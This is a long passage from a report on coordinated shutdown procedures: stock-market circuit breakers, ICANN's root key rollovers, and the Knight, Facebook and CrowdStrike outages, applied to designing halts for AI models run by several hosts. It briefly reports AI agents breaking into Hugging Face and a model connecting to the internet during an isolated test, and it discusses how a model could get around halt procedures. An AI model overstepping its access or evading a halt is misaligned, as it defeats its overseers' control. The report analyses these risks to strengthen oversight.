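CME's own price limits had caused a further problem. Its S&P 500 futures could fall by no more than 5% overnight, and they hit that limit before three of the halts, so traders couldn't use them to tell whether shares were about to open 7% down. In October 2020 CME widened the limit to 7% and arranged for futures to restart five minutes before shares, which gives the auctions a price to work from. Nasdaq sped up its options systems and added price ranges to its reopening auctions. The working group recommended that the other exchanges adopt the NYSE's testing duty and asked S&P Dow Jones Indices to have an independent company calculate a backup index, but it didn't recommend connecting CME to the automatic messages.

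The task force and the working group chose to keep most of the design. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, and several members at first doubted whether trading should stop so early. They considered starting the circuit breaker at 9.45 a.m., or using a higher trigger for the first 15 minutes. But traders had grown used to the rule by the fourth halt, and members saw more risk in a complicated, untested replacement. The task force avoided recommending any change that didn't fix a fault it had observed. This is a sensible policy for a procedure that many companies have to build into their software, because some of them may introduce errors with each revision.

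It is less clear whether the halts calmed the market. The working group thought they did, because prices became steadier afterwards. The SEC considered the evidence inconclusive. Share prices normally move most just after the opening and settle later in the morning, so they might have steadied anyway. A separate study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found that prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but that more people traded and bought the shares that had fallen hardest. It concluded that the halts help stabilise the market. It also found that exchanges reopened at significantly different times, despite their common rules.

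### Whether traders rush to sell

When people expect a trading halt, they may sell before it starts, which pushes prices down faster and brings the halt on sooner. Traders call this the magnet effect. MIT Sloan describes a theoretical model that compares a market with a circuit breaker to the same market without one. In the model, prices become more volatile as they approach the trigger, and the chance of reaching it rises at an increasing rate.

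China seems to have experienced this in January 2016. Its new circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move and for the rest of the day at 7%. Within four trading days the market had hit both triggers twice, and the authorities suspended the scheme. The small gap between the two levels probably made things worse, since anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had little time left. The American halts of October 1997 followed a similar pattern, with the second closing the market for the day 24 minutes after trading resumed from the first.

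The evidence on a magnet effect in March 2020 is mixed but mostly reassuring. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study published by the exchanges' trade association, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought that price falls appeared to accelerate towards the trigger, but noted that nobody could observe the same days without a circuit breaker. The working group argued against a magnet effect because the index kept falling past 7% after the halts and settled at levels unrelated to either trigger, but this is little evidence about the minutes before a halt. Its better evidence is that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March and 12.18% on 16 March, and both times turned back just short of a trigger.

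A similar effect could occur in AI. A developer that expects a pause next week has a reason to finish its training run or release its model this week. A trigger that developers can see approaching should therefore come with limits that tighten gradually, so that developers gain less by hurrying.

### Borrowing the design for AI

The division of work between exchanges would suit a model running at several cloud companies. The developer could act as the listing exchange and send one halt message in a standard format. Each host would stop its copies automatically and wait for a restart message. The hosts would not need to be under the same law if the developer wrote the same clause into its contract with each of them. The developer and hosts could test the procedure on a quiet weekend with a model that no customer is using, and each host could report which messages its systems failed to process.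 CME's experience suggests that the developer should check most carefully any host that still relies on a person listening to a call.

The trigger is much harder to copy. The S&P 500 is a public number that changes every second, and everybody accepts it as a measure of the market. No such number exists for the danger of an AI model. The evidence may be a private report of a jailbreak, whose importance the developer and the government can dispute for weeks, as they did over Fable. Automatic halts make more sense for narrow events that software can detect, such as a model connecting to the internet during a supposedly isolated test. Even the stock market's trigger misses some failures. It would not have stopped Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software flooded the market with orders in 2012, because the index stayed far from any level that would halt trading.

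*Market-wide circuit breakers*, a critique by the trading firm Optiver, notes another gap in the coordinated rules, which don't apply before the market opens or in extended trading hours. The exchanges are still working on overnight limits for individual shares, according to the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*. AI models run all night, so a procedure for halting them has to work at any hour.

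The SEC can reject an exchange's rules and require the exchange to take part in tests. Its approval also puts exchanges on firmer legal footing than AI developers, who worry about competition law. No regulator has similar power over every AI developer and host, some of which are in other countries. A group of American companies could still adopt matching procedures voluntarily, but these wouldn't bind companies that stayed out.

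A mistaken halt also does much less harm on a stock exchange. After 15 minutes traders still own the same shares, and an exchange can cancel trades that went through despite the halt, whereas a host can't undo what an AI agent has already done. A hospital that loses a model for 15 minutes may need a person to take over at once. It could cope better with a short hold if its staff had practised that handover.

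## The replacement of the internet's root signing key

The thousands of organisations that look up internet addresses for their users have twice had to accept a new cryptographic key on a fixed date, in October 2018 and October 2026. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's naming system, planned both changes. It could publish the key and the date, but it couldn't order an internet provider in Ireland to get ready. The SEC can make every US stock exchange follow the same trading halt, but nobody has that kind of authority over the organisations that had to accept the new key.

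### What the key does

When someone types example.com into a browser, a computer at their internet provider, called a resolver, looks up the matching numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). The resolver queries a root server, which refers it to the servers for .com, which refer it to those for example.com. An attacker who inserted a false answer into this exchange could send the user to a fake bank website.

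Digital signatures guard against that. The root signs a fingerprint of .com's key, and .com signs a fingerprint of example.com's key, so each level authenticates the key of the level below it. A resolver that checks signatures needs to trust only one key in advance, the root key signing key (KSK).

If the root starts signing with a new key and a resolver knows only the old one, the resolver treats genuine answers as forgeries and returns errors. Its users then can't reach websites by name, even though the sites are working. *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root* (Müller, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) reports that the worst estimate before the first replacement was that up to 13% of internet users could be cut off. The paper is an independent measurement study by researchers who had also helped to monitor the change.

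### A plan in eight phases

The first root key dates from 2010, and the people running the root expected to replace it after about five years. Planning began in 2013, stopped while the US government arranged to give up its oversight of the system, and resumed in 2015. A design team that included outside volunteers produced ICANN's *Root Zone KSK Rollover Plan* (2016). ICANN, Verisign and an agency of the US Commerce Department then turned it into operational plans. Verisign maintains the root zone, the master file at the top of the DNS. ICANN published the operational plans in July 2016, and Larson (2016) told network operators about them in *Plan documents for root KSK roll project now available*.

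| Phase | Step | Date it took place |
|---|---|---|
| A | ICANN generates the new key | 27 October 2016 |
| B | ICANN copies the key to a second secure device and publishes it on the web | 2 February 2017 |
| C | ICANN signs the first key set that includes the new key | 27 April 2017 |
| D | The new key appears in the root zone, while the old one still signs | 11 July 2017 |
| E | The new key starts signing | 11 October 2018, a year late |
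| F | The root zone marks the old key as revoked, then drops it | 11 January and 22 March 2019 |
| G and H | ICANN deletes the old key from each secure device | 16 May and 14 August 2019 |

Most of the changeover happened in phase D. Many resolvers update themselves by checking the root zone. When a new key appears there under the old key's signature, the resolver waits 30 days and then trusts the new key if it has been there throughout. The wait prevents someone who has stolen the old key from immediately introducing their own. Operators whose software lacked this feature could install the new key by hand or get it through a software update. They could do this at any time before phase E, so they didn't all have to act at once.

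ICANN's *Operational Plans for the Root KSK Rollover* lists separate documents for the rollover steps, monitoring, publicity and backing out. ICANN first tested its own systems and its exchanges with Verisign, and all the tests succeeded, according to its *Parts of the KSK Roll Already Performed in 2017*. ICANN also set up public test environments where outside operators could check whether their resolvers would pick up a new key.

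Under ICANN's four-page *2018 KSK Rollover Back Out Plan* (2018), the partners open a telephone conference before each change and watch the traffic at several root servers. Anyone who sees a sign of trouble alerts the conference, which decides whether to intervene, using whichever option leads to a stable state fastest. If the new key caused failures in phase E, the partners would return to the old key's signature, but if the revocation in phase F caused failures, they would go forward and remove the old key early. The conference stays open for at least 72 hours, longer than the 48 hours for which resolvers may keep a copy of the root's keys.

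Backing out in phase E would probably have helped quickly, because a resolver that has failed to verify the keys soon tries again and would have found the old signature. The criteria for backing out were much less precise than the steps for doing it. They include a "significant rise in queries" from many networks and "reports of distress", with no numbers. The plan treats a back-out as a last resort and doesn't describe how to recover after one.

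### The warning of September 2017

ICANN originally planned to start signing with the new key on 11 October 2017, but it had no direct way to know how many resolvers trusted that key. In late 2015 an engineer began designing a way for resolvers to report their trusted keys to the root servers. The standard came out in April 2017. He recalls in CircleID's *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (2017) that he thought this was probably too late to affect that year's change, but software makers adopted the standard quickly.

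By September, about 1,300 addresses a day were sending these reports to Verisign's two root servers. The 30-day wait had ended in August, and most of the reporting resolvers had picked up the new key. Around 8%, or only about a hundred addresses a day, had not, and their share had stopped shrinking. Verisign told ICANN, which found the same pattern in its own data.

The plan let the partners extend any phase by one or more quarters if new information suggested trouble in the next, according to a clause quoted in slides by Beccalli (2018). ICANN used this clause on 27 September, two weeks before the planned switch to the new key. Because the old key was still safe, the delay did little harm and the root kept working as before.

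The measurements showed that some resolvers reported only the old key, but not how many people relied on those resolvers. A report from a provider with a million customers counted the same as one from a forgotten test machine. Reports could also pass through other equipment, which disguised their origin, and ICANN had no way to query a resolver for more details.

The figures got worse over the winter, when they should have improved if operators were gradually fixing their systems. In ICANN's data for early 2018, about 508,000 of 1.2 million addresses reported only the old key. Müller and colleagues examined 6,702 of these addresses that had sent one report and hardly anything else to a particular root server in March. Many had looked up the domain of the same virtual private network (VPN) provider, whose Android app contained its own copy of the old key but not the new one. The researchers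 contacted the company on 17 April, and the share of addresses reporting only the old key fell after the company updated its products.

Much of the alarm about the world's resolvers had therefore come from one company's app. The app's users would still have had a problem, but it would have differed from an internet provider's failure, and a single supplier could fix it. AI companies watching for misuse across several hosts could make the same mistake if they counted alerts without knowing what caused them.

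### Going ahead without a number

ICANN asked the public for an objective measure of the likely harm and an acceptable level of it. The discussion produced neither, according to ICANN's *Plan for Continuing the Root KSK Rollover* (2018). ICANN still proposed to go ahead, with every remaining date postponed by one year, and to ask its board to approve. The board took advice from several expert committees. One of them, the RZERC (2018), which reviews changes to the root, had confidence in the other committees' assessments and little to add.

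By mid-2018 the share of resolvers reporting only the old key was back at around 8%, roughly the level that had led ICANN to postpone. But ICANN now understood the figure better, because researchers had estimated that few users depended on those resolvers. The extra year had also given everyone more warning. It would have been hard to write a threshold in 2016 that would have led to the right decision both times.

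Without a threshold, an operator who thought the change too risky had no agreed figure to point to and had to trust the board's judgment. The board could at least take months to decide, but the people deciding whether to halt an AI model may have only an hour.

### 11 October 2018

The new key began signing at 16:00 UTC. Resolvers switched to the new key set as their stored copies of the old one expired. Müller and colleagues tracked the change with about 10,000 small measuring devices around the world. The new set had reached 7% of their measuring points after one hour, more than half after 16 hours, and 99.5% after 48 hours. The last few took another 11 days.

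This spread the risk a little like a staged release, although nobody had assigned the operators to stages. Some chose their own timing. For example, a large European internet provider fetched a fresh copy of the old set just before the change so that it could spend nearly two days watching what happened to everyone else.

SIDN Labs' *A successful root KSK rollover* describes how seven organisations, including ICANN, universities and network bodies, jointly monitored the change to give early warning of problems. After 72 hours, ICANN had received no direct reports of trouble and knew of fewer than ten indirect ones, mostly minor, according to its *Root Zone KSK Rollover update* (2018). It also knew of two outages that might be connected, one of them at the Irish provider Eir. ICANN's *Review of the 2018 DNSSEC KSK Rollover* (2019) concluded that there had been no significant outages and called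 the event an overwhelming success.

The independent figures mostly support this, with more detail about what went wrong:

| Measurement by Müller and colleagues | Number |
|---|---|
| Resolvers observed | 35,719 |
| Began rejecting genuine answers at some point | 970 |
| Stopped checking signatures | 747 |
| Showed clear signs that the new key was the cause | 359 |
| Of these, back to normal within an hour | 218 |
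| Back to normal later, typically after more than 39 hours | 138 |
| Still failing when the measurements ended | 3 |

About 1% of the measuring points could get no valid answers at some time after the change, most of them for an hour or less. Many users had a second resolver to fall back on, but Eir's customers had an outage. The company's resolvers sent a burst of requests for the root's keys, peaking a day after the change, which Müller and colleagues consider a strong sign that the new key caused the outage. ICANN's verdict is fair for the internet as a whole, but a global average can easily hide an outage at one country's provider.

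### The revocation nobody worried about

On 11 January 2019 the root zone marked the old key as revoked. Verisign's *Unexpected Effects of the 2018 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2019) reports that everyone involved expected a "non-event". By then, the planners feared only that the larger message carrying both keys might not get through some networks, but the message caused very few problems.

They hadn't foreseen how much requests for the root's keys would increase. Before October, Verisign's two root servers had received about 15 million of these requests a day. The change of key raised that to 75 million. The daily number passed 200 million within a day of the revocation and kept growing until it exceeded a billion in March, about 7% of all the traffic those servers received.

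One source of the repeated requests for the keys was a laboratory exercise that a university in the American Midwest had left running on virtual machines. The researchers worked out from the course instructions that certain versions of BIND, a widely used resolver program, could get stuck requesting the keys if they had only the old one. They reproduced the behaviour in some of their own trials and suspected two separate bugs. The operators may not have noticed because a second resolver was answering their users' queries.

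A large rise in these requests from many networks was one of the criteria for backing out, which in this phase meant removing the old key early. The partners kept to the schedule and removed it on 22 March, and the surge stopped almost at once. Removing it earlier would probably have worked too, but some resolvers that hadn't yet seen the revocation would have kept trusting a retired key, so waiting was defensible. The 72-hour conference suited a failure that appeared as stored copies expired, but this one grew for ten weeks, which shows that the final stages of a plan need to be monitored as closely as the main change.

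The old key then began to reappear, and by the end of July 2019, 39% of reporting resolvers again listed it as trusted. Popular versions of Ubuntu still came with both keys, and a machine set up after the revocation had no way to detect that one had been revoked. Even Verisign's public resolver service restored the old key when it upgraded its software. An AI host could likewise restore a withdrawn model by rebuilding a server from an old image, so a check on the day of a halt isn't enough.

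### The second replacement

ICANN planned to replace the key every three years from then on, but the pandemic disrupted the in-person ceremonies at which staff and trusted outsiders handle it. ICANN generated a new key in 2023 but did not use it, because the secure devices that held it were nearing the end of their life. Staff generated another in April 2024. Roy Arends of ICANN told NOG.FI, a group of Finnish network operators, that the new date for the replacement was 11 October 2026, and apologised that it was a Sunday.

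The basic procedure stayed the same, but operators got much more time to prepare. The original plan for the first change was to put the new key in the root zone three months before use, and the postponement extended this to fifteen months. This time the new key was in the root zone for 21 months, from January 2025. CircleID's *Recognizing Lessons Learned From the First DNSSEC Key Rollover* (2019), which presents the recommendations of Müller and colleagues, had called for a standby key that resolvers already trust. IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root, now provides for one on its page *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. Each new key is to spend about two years on standby and could come into use early if necessary.

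In July ICANN reported that more than 95% of reporting resolvers trusted the new key. That was higher than in 2017, but it is still a share of resolvers, not of users. In August ICANN (2026) published a guide for operators, drawing on the first change, that explains what failures look like and how to fix them.

JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's announcement of 15 October that it had completed the switch as planned. ICANN was assessing reports that some systems were affected. The notice gives no count of them, and the detailed independent study of the first change took a year to appear, so it is too early to say which change went better. The revocation on 11 January 2027 will show whether the flood of requests returns.

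ICANN has also proposed changing to a different type of key, and consulted the public on the proposal from February to April 2026. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) records 12 responses, ranging from broad support to technical objections.

### Why operators follow a plan nobody can enforce

ICANN and its partners control the switch to a new root key, and everybody else has to react to it. An operator that hasn't prepared mainly harms its own customers, who complain. Most operators had to do very little, because their software followed the same published standard and updated itself. ICANN needed agreement from a few partners and software makers, and could reach the rest with publicity.

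An AI halt creates the opposite incentive. A cloud company that ignores a halt order keeps its product working and may gain customers from the hosts that obeyed. A copy of a model will also keep running without anything further from its developer.

A developer could change that by making each host's copy depend on an electronic permit that expires after an hour, for example. To halt the model everywhere, the developer would stop issuing permits, and each copy would stop running when its permit expired, without the host having to act. This would be risky for a hospital, since a fault in the permit system would have the same effect as a halt. It also wouldn't stop a thief who had removed the check. But it would put the developer in a position close to ICANN's, in which those who fail to act lose service.

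AI companies would find it harder to copy the openness of ICANN's plan. ICANN could publish every date and procedure because an operator gained nothing by misusing them. An AI company that published the exact steps for halting its system might help an attacker, or a model, get around them.

### When there is no time to postpone

Lewis (2019), an ICANN staff member, noted in the talk *KSK Rollover 2015-2019* that a key change could go faster, but "going fast" had never been the goal. The first change took about four years, from the design team's work to the deletion of the old key. Everyone knew the date, had a conference call open and was watching for trouble. A scheduled change therefore gives no practice in noticing intruders or finding out where they came from, which took up most of the time in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

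ICANN could respond to doubtful evidence by leaving the old key in place for another year, but the same caution in an emergency would let a model keep doing damage. ICANN's back-out plan would also be of little use in a halt, since returning to the earlier state would restart the model.

Replacing the key required only nearly complete compliance. In August 2019, about 1% of reporting resolvers still had only the old key, and the internet kept working. But if 1% of the copies of a dangerous model keep running, the halt may have failed, because an attacker can switch to any host still serving the model.

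If someone stole the root key and there were no standby, resolvers that update themselves would need at least 30 days to trust a replacement, and operators who could not wait would have to install it by hand. The standby arrangement shortens this delay, but the key changes every three years and the standby period lasts only two, so there is no trusted spare for about a year after each change. One of those years has just begun. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, staff will not generate the next key until 30 April 2027.

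## Three software failures in which practice had departed from procedure

Knight Capital, Facebook and CrowdStrike, unlike ICANN, had no chance to postpone, because each learned only after the damage had begun that its system didn't work as its staff believed. The failures began with routine work (a software release, a maintenance job and a security update, respectively), and none involved an attacker. The accounts are unusually detailed, although the one of Knight comes from a regulator's settlement with the firm and the others come mostly from companies describing their own mistakes.

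### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was a broker in New Jersey that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, traces the failure to 2003, when Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.

Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares as it traded them. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and Power Peg traded 100 at a time, the counter stopped it after ten trades. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would keep trading past the customer's total if anything switched it on.

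Nothing activated Power Peg for the next seven years. In July 2012 Knight was preparing its order router, the program that sends orders to exchanges, for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors, which the SEC approved on 3 July and which was due to start on 1 August. Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated it. The flag would send an order to the new scheme on servers with the new code, but it would start Power Peg on any server that still had the old code.

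On 27 July, Knight began installing the new code on the router's eight servers, a few at a time. A technician missed one server. Nobody noticed, and no written procedure required a second technician to check, although other groups at Knight had written procedures for releasing software. Installing the code gradually probably gave little protection, because the orders that would use the new code didn't arrive until the scheme opened.

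The first sign of trouble came at about 8.01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began emailing a group of staff about a "Power Peg disabled" error. It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9.30 a.m., and in that time someone could have found the missed server. But Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth started Power Peg, which kept buying and selling for customers whose orders were already complete. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million on these positions. Other investors also paid or received the wrong prices. In 37 of the stocks,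 Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by over 10%.

Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Rollback is a standard response to a faulty release, and staff may well have suspected the new code because it was the latest change. Without it, the flag started Power Peg on those servers too. If the orders were spread evenly across the eight servers, the share reaching Power Peg would have risen from 12.5% to 100%.

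Knight could have stopped the losses without understanding them by disconnecting the router from the market. It had no procedure for doing so when the router behaved abnormally, and the SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Senior staff saw unusual positions building up when the market opened, in an account with a limit of $2 million, but nothing enforced the limit. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's unwanted positions eventually came to more than 3,000 times the limit. The firm knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because it already had them for some strategies of one trading group.

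Knight could have avoided most of the loss with a rule telling staff to disconnect the router whenever the account exceeded ten times its limit and nobody could explain why within five minutes. If the losses had built up evenly, stopping after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million. OpenAI adopted a similar rule for its alarms after its agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

Knight had an earlier warning from one of its own rehearsals. In October 2011 it ran a weekend disaster recovery test using invented data. On Monday morning one trading desk was still using that data to quote prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved and added a test-data check to a checklist, but did not examine whether its other systems could also send bad orders. Its formal review of risk controls had much the same weakness. Staff mostly listed the existing controls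 and confirmed that they worked, which could not reveal that a control was missing.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to the markets. By then the firm had merged with a competitor.

### Facebook, 4 October 2021

The outage at Facebook, now called Meta, began during routine maintenance of its backbone, the private network that links its data centres. Someone issued a command meant only to assess the backbone's capacity, but it disconnected every link. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that a tool for auditing such commands should have blocked it, but the tool had a bug.

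A safeguard that worked as designed then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which supply the addresses of its services, stop advertising their own location when they can't reach the data centres, so that users are sent from a site with a bad connection to a healthy one. With the backbone down, the servers at every site stopped advertising at once, and nobody outside could find them even though they were still running.

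The effects spread beyond Facebook. The company let stored copies of its addresses expire quickly, so its names soon disappeared from the world's resolvers (Huston, 2021, *Learning from Facebook's Mistakes*). The resolvers then repeated their requests, much as they did for the root keys in 2019. Huston, chief scientist of the Asia-Pacific internet registry APNIC, cites an estimate by the network company Cloudflare that resolvers were handling 30 times their usual number of queries.

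Facebook's engineers couldn't reach the data centres over the normal network or the separate one kept for emergencies. Many of their tools for investigating outages also needed DNS. Facebook therefore sent people to the data centres, where strict security delayed them at the entrance and then at the equipment, which is hard to modify even in person. The outage lasted about six hours and affected services that, by the company's count, had some 3 billion users. TechTarget, a trade publication, points out that Facebook has not explained why the emergency network failed.

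The company still considered strict security worth a slower recovery from what it hoped would be a rare event. That is a reasonable choice for Facebook, but anyone planning an AI halt should check what the halt depends on. For example, a developer's staff might use their own model to search logs and write commands, and would lose that help as soon as they stopped the model.

Restarting went much better, because Facebook had practised it. In its "storm" drills, the company took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline to test how the rest of its systems responded. Staff knew that turning everything back on at once could cause a surge of traffic and new crashes. Power use at individual data centres had also fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden increase could have damaged electrical systems. Staff therefore increased the load gradually, and the services came back without another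 general failure.

Facebook had never run a storm drill in which the whole backbone was down. Its drills took one part offline and left the rest to carry the load, so they were unlikely to reveal that the recovery tools needed the backbone. Cutting the real backbone in a drill might have caused the outage sooner, which helps explain why nobody had tried it.

Meta has since found ways to make severe drills less risky. *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes how its engineers prepared to cut the power to an entire region without warning the region's systems first. They tested individual dependencies in regions that were not yet in use, then in "shadow" copies of working regions, then in the newest and smallest working regions. Finally, they switched off large regions that ran storage and AI. Even this severe test removes only one region and leaves the network between the others intact.

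*How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a talk by a member of Meta's reliability team, lists continuous checks of recovery tools and procedures among the things that have helped the company. Without such checks, a recovery tool can stop working and nobody may notice until they need it.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that organisations install on their computers. Part of it, called the sensor, runs inside the core of the Windows operating system and loads early as the machine starts, so it can catch malicious programs that start later. An error in the sensor can crash the whole computer.

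CrowdStrike sent out two kinds of update with very different precautions. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a new version of the sensor went first to the company's own machines, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Updates called Rapid Response Content, which describe suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for, had no staged release. CrowdStrike treats them as configuration data, not code. It wanted to send them out fast because they are of little use if they arrive a week after a new kind of attack.

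The fault that caused the crash dated from February 2024, when CrowdStrike released a sensor that could detect attacks that used named pipes, channels through which Windows programs exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition of the new feature listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm as long as the rule for the 21st input was a wildcard, which matches anything, because the sensor then did not need to read the missing value.

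CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all used a wildcard for the 21st input. So did the four sets of detection rules it released in March and April, which worked well. On 19 July it released two more sets, one of which required a specific value for that input. An automatic validator approved it because the validator was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 inputs. There were only 20, so when the sensor tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of its data and crashed Windows.

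CrowdStrike had based its release decision on a test in March, its trust in the validator and the four earlier successful releases. None of these was evidence about the 21st input, because the test and the earlier releases had never used it and the validator contained the same mistake as the definition it was checking.

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. By then it had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024), and disrupted airlines, banks, media companies and healthcare.

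Almost any staged release would have caught the error. Computers crashed the next time Windows notified the sensor of the relevant activity, so releasing the update to a handful of CrowdStrike's own computers first would probably have revealed it. Even a badly run staged release would have reduced the damage. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected machines and still taken 78 minutes to react, about 85,000 would have crashed.

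Withdrawing the update protected machines that connected later but did not repair those that had already crashed. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that the affected machines crashed each time they restarted. Such a computer may never run long enough to receive the correction, so people in other organisations had to do most of the repair work. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) acknowledges the "round-the-clock efforts" of its customers and partners.

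Repairs took far longer than the withdrawal. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) puts the share of Windows sensors online at over 97% on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July, which is within normal weekly variation. These figures include the machines that never crashed, so they make the repairs look faster than they were.

CrowdStrike has since introduced staged release for rapid updates and given customers more control over when they receive them. It also corrected the number of inputs, added a check that stops the sensor from reading past its data, and hired two outside firms to review the code.

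AI developers could easily create a similar exception. A company might release a new model in careful stages but send a change to its safety filters to every customer at once, because the change seems less important or more urgent. A halt order also has to go to every host at once, since a host that waits to see what happens elsewhere leaves the model running. But the developer can do a staged release of the software that carries out the order long before anyone needs it.

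Other large providers have had related failures since. Cloudflare's *Code Orange Fail Small Complete* describes how the company changed the way it releases configuration after two global outages in late 2025. The company also revised its "break glass" procedures, which let staff bypass normal controls in an emergency. Amazon Web Services had an outage in October 2025 in which an old set of addresses overwrote a newer one. AWS explains that an automatic check meant to prevent this had run correctly, but its result was out of date by the time the system relied on it. Staff eventually had to intervene manually.

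### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers have a general description of what these companies got wrong. In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, Hollnagel (2017) distinguishes work as imagined, how people assume they or others should do a job, from work as done, what people actually do. This distinction goes back to French studies of work in the 1950s.

The difference between plan and practice is easy to correct when people plan their own work. Someone who expects to finish three tasks by lunch and has finished one can change the plan. Correcting it is much harder when people plan for others who will work at another time and place, because the planners may have old or incomplete information and get little chance to see what happens and adjust. Much of a joint plan for halting a model is written for others in this way, with a developer's staff writing steps for engineers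 at a cloud company whose systems the staff may never have seen.

Hollnagel adds that every procedure assumes a "world as imagined", meaning the conditions in which people will carry it out. This idea fits the three failures better than the simpler contrast between planned and actual work, because staff mostly worked as expected on systems that were not in the expected state.

| Failure | What the company assumed | What was true | Written procedure that staff are known to have broken |
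|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | All eight servers had the new code | One still had the old code | None, since the router group had no written release procedure |
| Facebook | The audit tool would block a dangerous command | The tool had a bug | None reported |
| CrowdStrike | The sensor supplied 21 inputs | It supplied 20 | None, since rapid updates were exempt from staged release |

The theory fits all three failures, but nearly any accident involves somebody who believed something false. The distinction therefore explains little until an investigator identifies the belief and finds out why nobody checked it. It also doesn't predict which assumption will fail. Its practical value is that it gives planners a reason to watch people do the work, including on days when nothing goes wrong, instead of relying on the written procedure.

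Shorrock's *Work-as-imagined and work-as-done* adds several more categories, including work as prescribed and work as simulated. Work as simulated is a useful category for thinking about exercises. Facebook's engineers had an accurate idea of how to recover from the failures they had simulated, and their "storm" drills helped them on the day of the outage. The drills misled them only about the kind of failure they had not simulated.

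### Practical drift

Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, developed a more specific theory in his book *Friendly Fire*. He calls it practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". ISHN's *Catch the invisible drift* recounts that he drew the theory from a 1994 accident in which two American fighter jets patrolling northern Iraq shot down two American helicopters, killing 26 people. He concluded that everyone involved had behaved much as theories of behaviour would predict.

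Drift is dangerous because a shortcut usually works. Suppose a firm makes 50 software releases a year, its technicians miss a server in one release out of 200, and it stops asking for a second check. It has about a 47% chance of going three years without missing a server. By then the staff may think the second check is a waste of time, and new colleagues may never have heard of it.

Snook's theory does not fully explain the three failures, because drift in his sense means that people gradually move away from a written procedure. Knight's router group had no written procedure for releases. Its software drifted instead, as small changes in 2003, 2005 and 2012 made an abandoned function more dangerous while staff had less reason to think about it. Facebook's account describes a tool with a bug and gives no sign that engineers had slowly relaxed a rule.

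CrowdStrike comes closest to drift. Its confidence grew with each successful release, and by July it was relying on a test from March. But the company had designed the exemption from staged release, and its staff followed the process as it stood, so a compliance audit would have found nothing wrong.

To keep a joint plan reliable, somebody has to check whether its assumptions are true as well as whether people follow it. Checking that people follow the plan will catch drift, but it would not have caught the missed server if the plan never mentioned a second check, or the 21st input if everyone followed an approved process.

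### When departures keep systems working

*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) argues that trying to close the gap by writing more detailed procedures and making people follow them can make a system less safe. The paper's explanation is that complicated work usually goes well because people adjust what they do to the conditions they meet. If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, investigators study the one failure and ignore the 9,999 successes, many of which may have depended on the same kind of adjustment.

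The argument applies to these three cases, which people study because they went wrong. Knight may have made many earlier releases with a single technician and no trouble. CrowdStrike's fast updates presumably stopped attacks that would have succeeded during a slow staged release. A fair judgment of either practice would need to count those benefits, which neither the SEC nor CrowdStrike tried to measure.

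Some of the best work during the failures was also improvised. Facebook's engineers had never drilled for the loss of the backbone. They went to the data centres and then adapted what they had learned from smaller "storm" drills. CrowdStrike's customers restored millions of computers they had not expected to lose.

Knight's staff improvised too, and made matters worse. They were changing a system that was still trading, with a mistaken idea of the cause and no time to test it. Facebook's services were already down, so its engineers could work more carefully. This suggests that a plan should be strict about when to stop a dangerous system and more flexible about how to repair it afterwards, when staff have time to use their judgment.

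Advocates of flexibility accept that it needs limits. EUROCONTROL's *Systems Thinking for Safety*, a paper from the European air traffic organisation, argues that staff must adapt to changing conditions and that rigid regulation destroys their ability to do so. It also argues that organisations must draw clear lines around what is acceptable. Hollnagel and colleagues likewise want to combine the two approaches, keeping many existing methods for investigating failures and adding the study of ordinary work that succeeds.

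Hollnagel advises treating the gap between procedure and practice as information. If a cloud company's engineers always skip the third step of a shutdown, they may be careless, or the step may be impossible on their system. The developer should find out which before insisting that they follow the step.

### Sources of the procedure gap

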